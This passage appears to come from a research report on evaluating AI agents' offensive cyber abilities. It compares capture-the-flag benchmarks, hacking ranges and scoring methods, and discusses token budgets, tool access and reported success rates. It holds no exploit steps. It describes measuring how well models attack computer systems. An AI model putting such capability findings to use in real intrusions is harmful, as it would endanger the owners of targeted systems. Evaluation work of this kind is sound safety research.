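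Marking checkpoints is also easier than judging an incident report, because whether an agent logged in to a machine is a matter of fact and each DeepRed challenge has a single route to the solution. The agreement in this experiment supports using models to grade progress in an attack, but researchers would have to measure agreement again for written reports such as those in *SecRespond*.

### How closely the tests match the missing challenges

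Even a well-designed test of several machines or a graphical interface differs from the CTF challenges that builders dropped, most of all in length. A dropped picture puzzle might take a person a minute, whereas the range The Last Ones takes about 20 hours. A model that fails the range could still solve most of the dropped challenges, so its score on the range would make the effect of dropping them look larger than it is.

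Testers also set very different limits on how much work an agent can do. A DeepRed run cost less than a dollar on average and ended after 60 actions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated networks, gives agents up to 500 rounds in one of its tasks and tells them to use as many as possible. A full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI has found that performance on that range keeps improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, which is 40 times the limit AISI uses for many of its short tasks. Some of the difference between two tests' results may come from these limits.

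Scores also depend partly on which tools the model has. In *HackWorld*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four challenges with the security tools and two without them. A builder who restored a dropped graphical challenge would therefore have to decide which tools to provide.

The scoring method can change the result even when the agent does the same thing. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 69% of the steps in The Last Ones, but it completed the whole range in only 30% of attempts. CTF benchmarks normally count only complete solutions, so 30% is the fairer figure to compare with them. DeepRed's 35% is more comparable to the 69%.

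Test designers also have different aims from CTF challenge writers. AISI designs its ranges to separate strong models from weak ones and builds new ranges when models succeed. Competition organisers write challenges to teach and entertain people, and many of those are easy. DeepRed uses existing challenges but selects them by some of the same rules as CTF benchmarks, so it shows how agents handle whole machines but not the other kinds of missing challenge.

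*HackWorld* comes closest to testing challenges that a benchmark left out. Ten of its CSAW challenges date from 2013 to 2016, before the validated set of *NYU CTF Bench* begins. With numbered labels on the screen, the four Claude models succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts on the older challenges and 3 of 56 on the newer CSAW challenges, with all three of those successes on the same challenge. There are too few successes to tell whether the older challenges are harder, and these models are now well behind the best. Running a current model on both groups, with a command line and the source files, would give a much clearer comparison.
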